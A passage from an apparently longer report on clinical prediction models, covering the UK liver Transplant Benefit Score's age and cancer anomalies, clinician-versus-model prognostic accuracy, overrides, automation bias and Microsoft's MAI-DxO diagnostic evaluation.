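patients in each group, where 7.84 follows from the 80% and the usual 5% significance level. For the death rates in the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% and 3.6%, that is about 12,000 per group, and a cluster trial would need more. A small hospital could not recruit them in a decade. *AI as an intervention*, which argues that developers should judge a model by its effect on patients, also calls randomised trials expensive and recommends silent trials and careful analysis of past data first, to select the models worth testing.

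The other objection is that models may change faster than they can be tested. Epic replaced its sepsis model after four years, and the Philadelphia team was already updating its model when it published the silent trial. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial, published in October 2026. By the time the trial has results, the developer may be selling a newer version.

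Updates can also introduce errors that a trial of the old version would not predict. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates with data from two American academic centres and found that adding laboratory results could make a model miss patients it should have flagged. The study did not show that missing these patients would have harmed them.

A trial can show within months whether staff respond to a model, so the time trials take is a weaker objection to them than it seems. The Pennsylvania trial took 20 weeks, and the health system was introducing the model anyway. Randomising the order in which clinics start adds little work to a rollout, and the ethics board waived individual consent because the risk was minimal. Effects on survival take longer to measure, but they depend on how staff respond and on the treatment as well as on the software, so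 a trial's result still has value after developers change a few weights.

It is reasonable to require at least one trial of a model and the care it prompts before many hospitals adopt them, but not a new trial at every hospital or for every version. The case for a trial is strongest when a model leads doctors to withhold treatment, because patients may die of an error that then does not show in the records. It is weaker when the model produces a list that prompts a conversation. To check an update, a hospital can run the new version silently alongside the old one and have clinicians review the patients whom only one of them flags. If the update changes the threshold for treatment or the treatment itself, the earlier trial no longer covers it.

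## What happened when a survival model ranked patients for liver transplants?

On 20 March 2018, the UK began to rank most adults waiting for a liver transplant by their Transplant Benefit Score. One survival model estimates how long a patient will live without a transplant, another estimates how long the same patient will live with the liver on offer, and the score is the difference. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, wrote in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that it expected the change to produce more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

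In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues write that before the score was introduced, each liver went to a transplant centre according to region, and the centre chose a recipient by estimated need. They believe the UK was the first country to offer organs by a statistical prediction of benefit.

### From donor to patient

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out who gets a liver after a donor's brain death. Staff first offer it to super-urgent patients anywhere in the country, then to children with one type of liver cancer and people who need several organs. If nobody in these groups can use it, a computer ranks the remaining adults. The top patient's centre has 45 minutes to reply. The surgeon can refuse the liver or accept it for the patient named in the offer,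 but cannot give it to someone else on the ward who they think needs it more.

Under older rules, livers from donors after circulatory death, whose hearts have stopped, go to the centre in the donor's region, and clinicians there choose the recipient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail.

The score therefore has less influence over who receives a liver than its reputation suggests. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025, a quarter of them after circulatory death. Named offers to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, the two groups that the score ranks, led to 2,389 transplants, just over a third of the total. One time in ten, the computer instead offers a liver to a separate list of people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching,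 whose suffering a survival estimate does not capture. Surgeons also turned down many offers. Sixty-nine patients received 11 or more offers, and one received 34.

### What the five-year limit does

Both models look only five years ahead. For each patient, the computer adds up the probability of being alive on each of the next 1,826 days, once with the liver and once without it:

score = Σ S₂(t|x, d) − Σ S₁(t|x), for t = 1 to 1,826

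Here x stands for the patient's characteristics and d for the donor's. S₁ is the probability of being alive on day t without a transplant, and S₂ is the same probability with this liver. Each sum is the number of days the patient can expect to live within the five years. A patient who would die today without the liver but would certainly survive five years with it would score the maximum of 1,826.

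In 2024, researchers examined how the score treats patients of different ages. They calculated scores using representative synthetic data and the ages and blood results of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002. The table gives the medians. UKELD is the older British measure of liver disease severity, based on a few blood markers.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
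|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant but by only 26 days with one, so the score mostly measures how soon the model predicts a patient will die on the waiting list. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the second model has little effect on the ranking because about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant. Nearly every group can therefore expect to live about four and a half of those five years.

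The limit also caps younger patients' scores. Someone with 861 expected days without a transplant can gain at most 965 more within the five years. Even if the operation were certain to succeed, this patient would score far below the older group's median of 1,317.

Over a whole lifetime, the order could be reversed. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three more years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live nine months without one and 12 years with one. The transplant gives the younger patient 27 extra years and the older one about 11, but the score counts only the first five years.

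A lifetime horizon would create a different problem. Even if the 65-year-old would die this week without a transplant, the gain from one would be no more than 12 years, and the liver would go to a 30-year-old who could have waited. The choice of horizon therefore determines how much a death now counts against decades of life later, which is a moral question. The scheme's developers chose five years for a practical reason. In a passage that Narayanan and colleagues quote, they explain that five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not.

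Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Scottish data support a weaker claim. Three quarters of the younger patients scored below 1,095, and three quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116. Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to reach such a score.

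Younger people still received livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) compares patients on the waiting list in 2018–19 with those who received a liver from one of 559 donors. Livers went to 49 of 96 patients aged 17 to 29, 107 of 280 in their thirties and forties, and 213 of 394 aged 60 or over. These figures count every transplant from those donors, so some of the younger patients may have received a liver that surgeons had refused for higher-ranked patients.

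The first model may not be wrong about age. In the same year, 7% of patients aged 60 or over died waiting or became too ill for surgery, compared with 3% of those aged 17 to 49. This suggests that older patients did need a transplant sooner, but it is doubtful that the difference is as large as the model's 263 days against 861. The score adds up survival over five years, but nearly all patients die, receive a transplant or leave the list within two, and NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledges that the lack of deaths after that point may make the estimates unreliable. The sickest patients also tend to get a liver first and so drop out of the data on survival without one. This is informative censoring, which distorts net benefit calculations. Neither the American nor the Eurotransplant allocation score gives priority by age.

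### A tumour that improved the forecast

The score's first version ranked patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, in a way that made no clinical sense. Between two otherwise identical patients, the waiting-list model predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. This reduced the estimated benefit of a transplant, so patients with cancer ranked lower. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, described the anomaly.

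It arose because the waiting-list model consists of two models, one fitted to patients with cancer and one to patients without. Each has its own weights and baseline survival, and the fitting doesn't require them to give consistent predictions for the same person. For example, a patient's blood results might give a 70% chance of surviving a year on the list. If a scan then finds a tumour and staff enter it, the computer switches to the cancer model, which might return 85%.

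Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The reasons for listing may also matter. Someone with cancer can join the list with a liver that works fairly well, but someone without cancer whose blood results are equally good must have some other serious problem, which the model may capture poorly. Unlike the pneumonia model that made asthma look protective, this one had no single weight that a doctor could have spotted as absurd, so the fault appeared only when somebody ran the same patient through both formulas.

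The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were receiving few offers, and in November 2019 NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group agreed to investigate. Its statisticians then simulated different versions of the score on the 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations from 2018–19. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list.

| | Deaths or removals for worsening illness | Livers for cancer patients | Estimated life-years |
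|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2018–19 | 61 | 66 (12%) | – |
| Simulation of the score then in use | 49 | 26 (5%) | 4,086 |
| Newer data, baseline from the earliest year | 51 | 15 (3%) | 4,131 |
| Newer data, baseline from the latest year | 45 | 116 (21%) | 3,740 |
| Recommended version | 48 | 82 (15%) | 3,886 |

The third and fourth rows use the same patients and the same kind of model, and differ only in which year of registration supplies the baseline survival for new patients. Few doctors would have known this setting existed, but changing it moved about a hundred livers from one group of patients to another and changed the number of deaths by six.

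The number of deaths hardly differed between versions, so the working group could not use it to choose among them. The group ruled out versions that ranked cancer patients first for fewer than 10% of livers, or for a larger share of livers than their share of the waiting list. It then replaced the registry baselines, which did not match clinical experience, with baselines simulated from published death rates. The recommended version had 200 fewer estimated life-years than the existing score. That estimate is weak evidence because the statisticians calculated it with one of the candidate models, but the working group was plainly choosing a fair share of livers for cancer patients as well as correcting a forecast.

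The correction left younger patients worse off. Liver cancer patients are older than others on the list, and in the recommended version people aged 60 or over received 45% of the livers, compared with 38% in reality. The share for patients aged 17 to 49 fell from 28% to 24%. The working group acknowledged this shift but still recommended the version. The updated score came into use in October 2022, almost three years after the advisory group took up the problem. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant changed it again, so that being in hospital no longer affected the scores of patients without cancer.

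Other doctors defended the score in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Critics had suggested using MELD, a score common in other countries, but Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD also has problems with cancer patients. The argument from Raj and colleagues is a reason to give some cancer patients less priority, but it does not explain why a tumour should lengthen a patient's expected survival without a transplant.

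### A warning in 2015 and a patient in 2023

A patient group described the age problem three years before the scheme began. In November 2014, the working group behind the scheme recommended ranking patients by benefit, and the patient group responded through official channels in 2015. In a passage that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, it wrote that capping survival at five years "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also pointed out that children and small adults had priority for small livers, while young adults would have to compete with everyone else, and that young people who wait a long time lose the years in which others start a career or a family.

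The scheme launched in 2018 with the five-year limit and kept it in the 2022 update. Narayanan and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how strongly the limit affected younger patients. In their 2024 paper, Allen and colleagues mention the limit among the scheme's weaknesses but do not discuss this effect.

Public information about the score concentrated on its 28 donor and recipient characteristics. The five-year limit is not on that list, because it is part of what the models predict. Someone checking the list for unfairness would look for sex, race or age, and might propose deleting them, but would not find the limit there. Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the models' target, survival within five years, and the scheme's aim of maximising the years of life gained. Better data on the 28 characteristics would have made the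 predictions more accurate but no fairer to a 30-year-old.

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions who needed a liver transplant. Narayanan and colleagues retell it. She learned by accident that a score would determine her place in the ranking, and her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked. When she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. She eventually found a web calculator, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison, one of the score's critics, that let her see how age changed the result.

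She also found that doctors could not override the score and that patients could not appeal against it. The allocation policy does refer to mechanisms for exceptional cases, and a national panel hears appeals from people who don't meet the normal criteria for joining the waiting list. But getting onto the list is of limited use to patients whose scores then keep them near the bottom.

Centres had more freedom with livers donated after circulatory death, which were outside the ranking. They could give these livers to patients who had ranked too low to be offered one by score, although the livers had a higher risk of failure. *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement from the charity PSC Support, calls them a "lifeline" for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts and is often diagnosed in young adults.

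### Did the scheme save lives?

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients lived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplant did not worsen. These were the promised results, and critics of the score do not dispute that fewer people died waiting.

The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied between 6% and 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's ninety-month review, so at least one later year was no better than before. Within two years of joining, the figure was 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before the scheme. But fewer livers were available after the change, and transplants from deceased donors fell from 1,017 in the year before it to an average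 of 883 a year, while about as many people joined the list. Fewer transplants would normally mean more deaths, so the results look better than the percentages alone suggest.

None of this isolates the effect of the models, because two other changes took effect on the same day in 2018. Livers began to go to patients nationally instead of regionally, and a central office replaced specialist nurses in making all the offers. A national list could have saved lives even under the old severity score, because a very sick patient in one region could now receive a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better estimate of need together account for the improvement. Because the whole country switched at once, no centres were left on the old system for comparison, as there would have been in a stepped-wedge trial.

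Two later events made the comparison even harder to interpret. For eight days in September 2019, an untested software change altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. From late March to early July 2020, during the first wave of covid-19, centres could give a liver to any of their patients instead of the named patient.

The developers' simulations come closer to a fair test because they apply different rules to the same donors and patients. Allen and colleagues compared ranking patients only by survival on the waiting list, only by survival after transplant, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference led to the fewest deaths and the most life-years. But the simulations rely on survival estimates from models, and their outcomes are better than those in practice. The simulation of the 2018 score produced 49 deaths or removals in a year when the real scheme had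 61.

Waiting also harms patients who survive. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations accepted that the scheme had reduced deaths, but said that some groups waited much longer than others and that some patients had become suicidal. One patient they quote waited more than three years and became too ill to work in the second. Such a patient counts as a success in the mortality figures, and the longer the model predicts the patient will survive without a transplant, the lower the patient's score.

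### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme and asked patients for their views, with help from the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025). The patient organisations wanted independent experts to check the calculation. They also asked for the weight given to age to be reconsidered and for quality of life to count.

By September there was a draft report. PSC Support's response to it describes these recommendations:

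- The revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients should have a way to appeal against their priority.
- The score should be simpler, with a tool that lets patients and doctors calculate it.
- Ranking should follow need, measured by more than UKELD and including quality of life where possible.
- Cancer and variant syndromes should join a single system, with standard extra points for some diagnoses.

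Ranking patients by need alone would abandon the 2018 aim of weighing need against the expected result of the operation. This would change little in practice, since the second model hardly affected the order. Removing age would help younger patients whose disease is as severe as an older person's, but it would also discard information about who is likely to die first. If older patients are in greater danger at the same UKELD score, more of them may die waiting. Quality of life is even harder to include because, as the draft acknowledges, doctors lack a validated way to measure it for this purpose.

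PSC Support points out that an appeals process needs the public calculator, because patients cannot challenge a number they have never seen. The process also needs criteria for deciding which appeals succeed, because moving one patient up the list moves another down.

Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation at NHS Blood and Transplant, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about cancer patients. Manas also thanked Doug Thorburn, who co-wrote the paper that reported the scheme's success, for his work on the review. Manas gave no date for a new score, and the allocation policy in force since October 2025 still ranks patients by transplant benefit.

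PSC Support says the draft report found that changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. The charity therefore wants clinicians to keep choosing who receives livers from donors after circulatory death until a new score has been shown to be fair.

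## Do clinicians judge better with the model, without it, or worse than it?

British doctors cannot override the Transplant Benefit Score. Whether allowing overrides would help patients depends partly on how well doctors predict survival themselves and on whether they notice when a formula is wrong about a particular patient.

### How well clinicians predict survival unaided

In the best-known study, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked doctors how long each of the 468 patients they had referred to hospice would live. The median forecast was 77 days and the median survival was 24, as White, Reid and colleagues (2016) report in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*. Christakis and Lamont counted a forecast as correct if it fell within a third of the actual survival, so for a patient who lived 30 days, a forecast of 20 to 40 days was correct. By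 this measure, according to *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*, the doctors were right 20% of the time and usually overestimated.

The doctors' 20% accuracy is less poor than it seems. If a patient's risk of dying were the same on every remaining day, a forecaster who knew that risk exactly and chose the best possible number of days would still come within a third of the actual survival only 25% of the time, because chance decides the day of death. The gap between 77 and 24 days is stronger evidence of poor forecasting, since chance errors would largely cancel out over 468 patients. Forecasts were also less accurate the longer a doctor had known the patient.

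White and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of patients nearing the end of life. When clinicians chose from a list of time spans, they picked the right one between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. The number of options explains little of this range, because two studies that offered only two options found 78% and 32%. No group of clinicians was consistently more accurate than another.

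Doctors can be too pessimistic about survival as well as too optimistic. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists predicted survival for 200 patients. They underestimated it in 44% of cases and overestimated it in 23%. Their confidence in a prediction was not significantly related to its accuracy.

Clinicians are better at ranking patients by expected survival than at estimating how long each will live. In a Japanese study of 2,036 cancer patients, described in *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, only 35% of forecasts were within a third of the actual survival time, but the correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.69. When clinicians estimated the probability that a patient would survive to a certain date, their AUC was between 0.74 and 0.78 in the few studies that White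 and colleagues found. Several of the covid-19 models described earlier did no better on new patients.

Asking clinicians for a range of survival times may also help. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists to estimate the survival times that 10%, 50% and 90% of similar patients would reach. These best-case, expected and worst-case estimates were well calibrated across 102 patients with incurable cancer.

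### Clinicians and models on the same patients

*Prognostic tools or clinical predictions* (Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2021) compared four published formulas with the forecasts of doctors and nurses for 1,833 people with advanced cancer in Britain, and found that none of the formulas predicted survival better than the clinicians. One was significantly worse at predicting who would survive three or six weeks. Another, the Feliu nomogram, underestimated survival. Its median estimate of the chance of surviving 60 days was 29%, compared with 50% for the clinicians, and 47% of the patients survived that long. A third, the Palliative Prognostic Score, uses the clinician's own forecast as one of its six inputs, so it is not independent of clinical judgement.

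A newer model, PiPS-B, predicted whether patients would live for days, weeks or months no more accurately than clinicians did. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* reports that the model and a forecast agreed between a doctor and a nurse were each right for 61% of patients. The clinicians' main weakness was missing patients who were about to die. According to *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, 77% of the patients whom doctors expected to die within a week did so, but doctors had identified only 37% of those who died in that time.

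A machine-learning model predicted death within three months better than oncologists did at City of Hope, a cancer centre in California. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) compared a gradient boosting model with 74 clinicians, who did not see its output. Whenever the clinicians ordered a new treatment for a patient with metastatic cancer, they were asked whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. They had answered "no" before 30% of the deaths. When the model's threshold was set so that it also flagged 30% of the deaths, 60% of the patients it flagged died within three months, compared with 35% of those for whom clinicians had answered "no".

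Much of this advantage came from patients very close to death. When the researchers left out visits in the last 36 days of life, the model's flags were about as reliable as the clinicians'. The difference was not significant for lung, genitourinary or rare cancers.

Asking clinicians whether a patient's death would surprise them may have made their judgment look worse, because a doctor can put the risk of death at 30% and still be surprised by it. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled 56 groups of patients and found that clinicians flagged 69% of those who died, although the usual question covers a year and many of the patients did not have cancer.

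The British and Californian results are compatible. Nearly all the British clinicians specialised in palliative care. Their patients typically had six weeks to live, and their predictions were compared with those of formulas that used a few inputs. The Californian clinicians had just ordered a treatment, which gave them a reason to hope, and the model used 493 items from the patient's record. We cannot tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered most.

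Smaller comparisons also give mixed results. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, a model predicted 92% of deaths among 100 sepsis patients, while internal medicine physicians predicted 72% with a similar rate of false alarms. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* found that one simple score ranked patients better than emergency doctors did, and that another was no different from the doctors. In *Mortality prediction upon hospital admission*, a senior physician's assessment was more strongly associated with death than any other factor examined.

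Combining the model's forecast with the clinician's has sometimes worked best. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes the model from SUPPORT, the trial in which survival estimates failed to change care. The model's AUC for six-month survival was 0.78 in new patients and rose to 0.82 when the researchers added the doctor's estimate. Combining forecasts does not always help. In *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, a score based on vital signs helped to separate the patients whom nurses considered high-risk, but the researchers found no such pattern when they combined the score with physicians' estimates.

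### Clinical against statistical prediction

Psychologists have argued over comparisons between clinicians and formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which a clinician and a formula had predicted the same outcome, such as recovery from a mental illness or a return to crime. The formula was at least as accurate as the clinician in nearly all of them.

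*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas in 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material. Most of the remaining studies were close to a tie, so the literature supports using a formula by default but doesn't show that clinicians judge badly.

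Meehl also gave the best-known argument for human judgment. Suppose a formula correctly gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a certain evening. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the prediction. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have been included as inputs. Medicine has many such facts. For example, a patient may have decided to refuse further treatment, or a laboratory may have mixed up two blood samples.

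The argument is sound for any single case, but a clinician who may override a formula must also recognise which cases are exceptions. In an invented example, a doctor and a model each predict whether 100 patients will survive the year. The doctor is right for 70 and the model for 80, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56 | 24 |
| Model wrong | 14 | 6 |

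The doctor and the model disagree about 38 patients, and the doctor is right about 14 of them, or 37%. If she always defers to the model, 80 predictions are correct. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, 75 are correct. If she overrides it only for the 14 patients with a "broken leg", 94 are correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding helps only when the doctor is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians left to their own discretion find too many exceptions.

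### How often does overriding help?

For prognostic models, hardly anyone knows, because hospitals rarely record whether a clinician saw the prediction.

The City of Hope results can be used to estimate what overrides would have achieved there. The counts in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages that Zachariah and colleagues published.

| Who flagged the patient | Predictions | Died within three months |
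|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model | 86 | 59 (69%) |
| Model only | 133 | 73 (55%) |
| Clinician only | 316 | 81 (26%) |
| Neither | 2,564 | 258 (10%) |

The clinician and the model disagreed about 449 predictions, and the clinician was right in about 31% of these, well below the half needed to match the model. But a missed death and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. Patients flagged only by clinicians had a 26% risk of dying, which is reason enough to talk with them about dying, and these flags would have found 81 patients whom the model missed at this threshold. If the same flags were used to stop chemotherapy because death is near, they would have been wrong about three patients in four. A hospital could therefore reasonably let a clinician's worry add patients to the list for a conversation, but require stronger evidence before changing treatment. It might also find some of the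 81 by lowering the model's threshold.

The clinicians were also slow to revise their opinions. Among patients who changed treatment and about whom the clinicians answered the question more than once, the correct answer changed for 155, but the clinicians changed their answer for only 31.

Direct studies of overrides come mostly from other kinds of software. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 warnings about prescriptions. Doctors overrode 53% of the warnings, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for warnings about allergies. Many allergy entries in records are out of date, and a doctor can learn this by asking the patient. The reviewers judged whether the override was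 reasonable, which is a weaker test than whether the patient came to harm.

The most careful measurement comes from American courts, where a formula advises judges on whom to release before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the formula, and seemed to rely more on relevant information it lacked and react less to striking events. Bail decisions differ greatly from cancer care, but the result suggests that a hospital should measure each clinician's overrides before deciding whether overriding generally helps or harms.

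### What happens when clinicians see the prediction

In the studies of prognosis above, clinicians and models made their forecasts separately. Experiments in which people see a model's output before deciding are less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, many outside medicine, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This loss occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision, which is what a prognostic model supports. According to MIT Sloan, the combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI.

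A little arithmetic shows why the stronger partner matters. If someone averages two forecasts, and neither is too high or too low overall, the typical error of the average is

√(h² + m² + 2ρhm) / 2

Here h and m are the typical errors of the human and the model, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With equal errors and a correlation of 0.3, averaging the two forecasts gives a typical error 19% smaller than that of either one. If the human's errors are twice as large as the model's and the correlation is the same, a clinician who gives her own forecast half of the weight increases the error by 24% compared with using the model alone. The best weight for her forecast is only about 10%, and even that reduces the error by just 2%.

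Whether a formula or a person combines the judgments may explain why some studies favour the pair and others do not. In SUPPORT, a formula set the weight given to each forecast. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar design, in which researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models on over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were the most accurate because people and models made different mistakes. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, a person combined the judgments. Meehl thought that clinicians could supply valuable observations but that a formula should add them up. The Palliative Prognostic Score and the CONCERN score, which is built on nurses' worry, both work this way.

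### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Clinicians who use a model can judge worse because of two opposite errors. One is automation bias, which is accepting the model's output despite other evidence against it. The other is keeping one's own opinion when the model is right. Average accuracy doesn't separate the two, so to measure automation bias, researchers have to show participants advice that the researchers know is wrong.

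Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the part of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. Without any prediction, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

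| Prediction shown | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) notes that explanations made no significant difference to the harm from biased predictions. This was so even though the explanations sometimes highlighted an area irrelevant to the diagnosis. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanations. Without explanations, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as good predictions raised it. At that ratio, a model would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about one in five of its predictions were as misleading as the biased ones.

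Training doctors to use AI does not stop wrong advice from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice on all six.

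Doctors also reject good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, let half of 50 doctors use the language model GPT-4 on difficult written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

The same group then tested decisions about treatment and further care, which are closer to the use of a prognostic model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked through five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with their usual references, but took about two minutes longer per case. They scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone, and the researchers found no sign that the doctors' input improved on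 the model's answers.

Clinicians can err by following a model's bad advice or by rejecting its good advice. A hospital cannot fix both errors by telling them to trust the model more or less. Warnings about automation bias, for example, will make clinicians reject some good advice along with some bad. To reduce both errors, clinicians need a way to tell which predictions are likely to be wrong, for instance because the developers' data included no similar patients.

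### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, an AI system that was the subject of a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

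Most earlier medical AI models received all the facts of a case at once. Microsoft's system instead decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to order more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the evaluation. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the published case doesn't mention a requested test, this model generates a plausible result. A third language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment.

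These results weaken one part of the broken-leg argument. Meehl's formula had a fixed list of inputs, so only a human could find out about the leg, but a system that chooses its own questions can ask about it. The clinician keeps an advantage with facts that nobody has put into words or recorded, such as how a patient looks today compared with yesterday. The simulation could not test this advantage.

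The Microsoft study is weaker evidence about prognosis and treatment than about diagnosis. Each simulated patient has one correct diagnosis, which a good enough investigator can find. For prognosis, the best possible forecast may be a 40% chance of dying, which no single outcome can prove right or wrong, and the study did not measure calibration. A correct diagnosis often narrows the choice of treatment, and may determine it for some of these rare diseases, but doctors deciding whether to continue chemotherapy already know the diagnosis.

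The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage, because each worked alone on cases that a hospital would give to a team of specialists. The emergency cases are a fairer test, and the gap on them was smaller but still large.

A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on the records of real patients whom the emergency department had already treated. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model also did well in experiments on managing patients' care. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to its system while physicians assess them independently.

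### How much of the evidence comes from care

In the studies of real patients, neither palliative care specialists nor short formulas were clearly better at forecasting over a few weeks. The model did better than oncologists at three months, at least for patients close to death. There is also some support for using the clinician's and the model's forecasts together, as long as a formula combines them. But clinicians in these comparisons never saw the model's forecast before they gave their own, so the studies don't show what they would have done with it.

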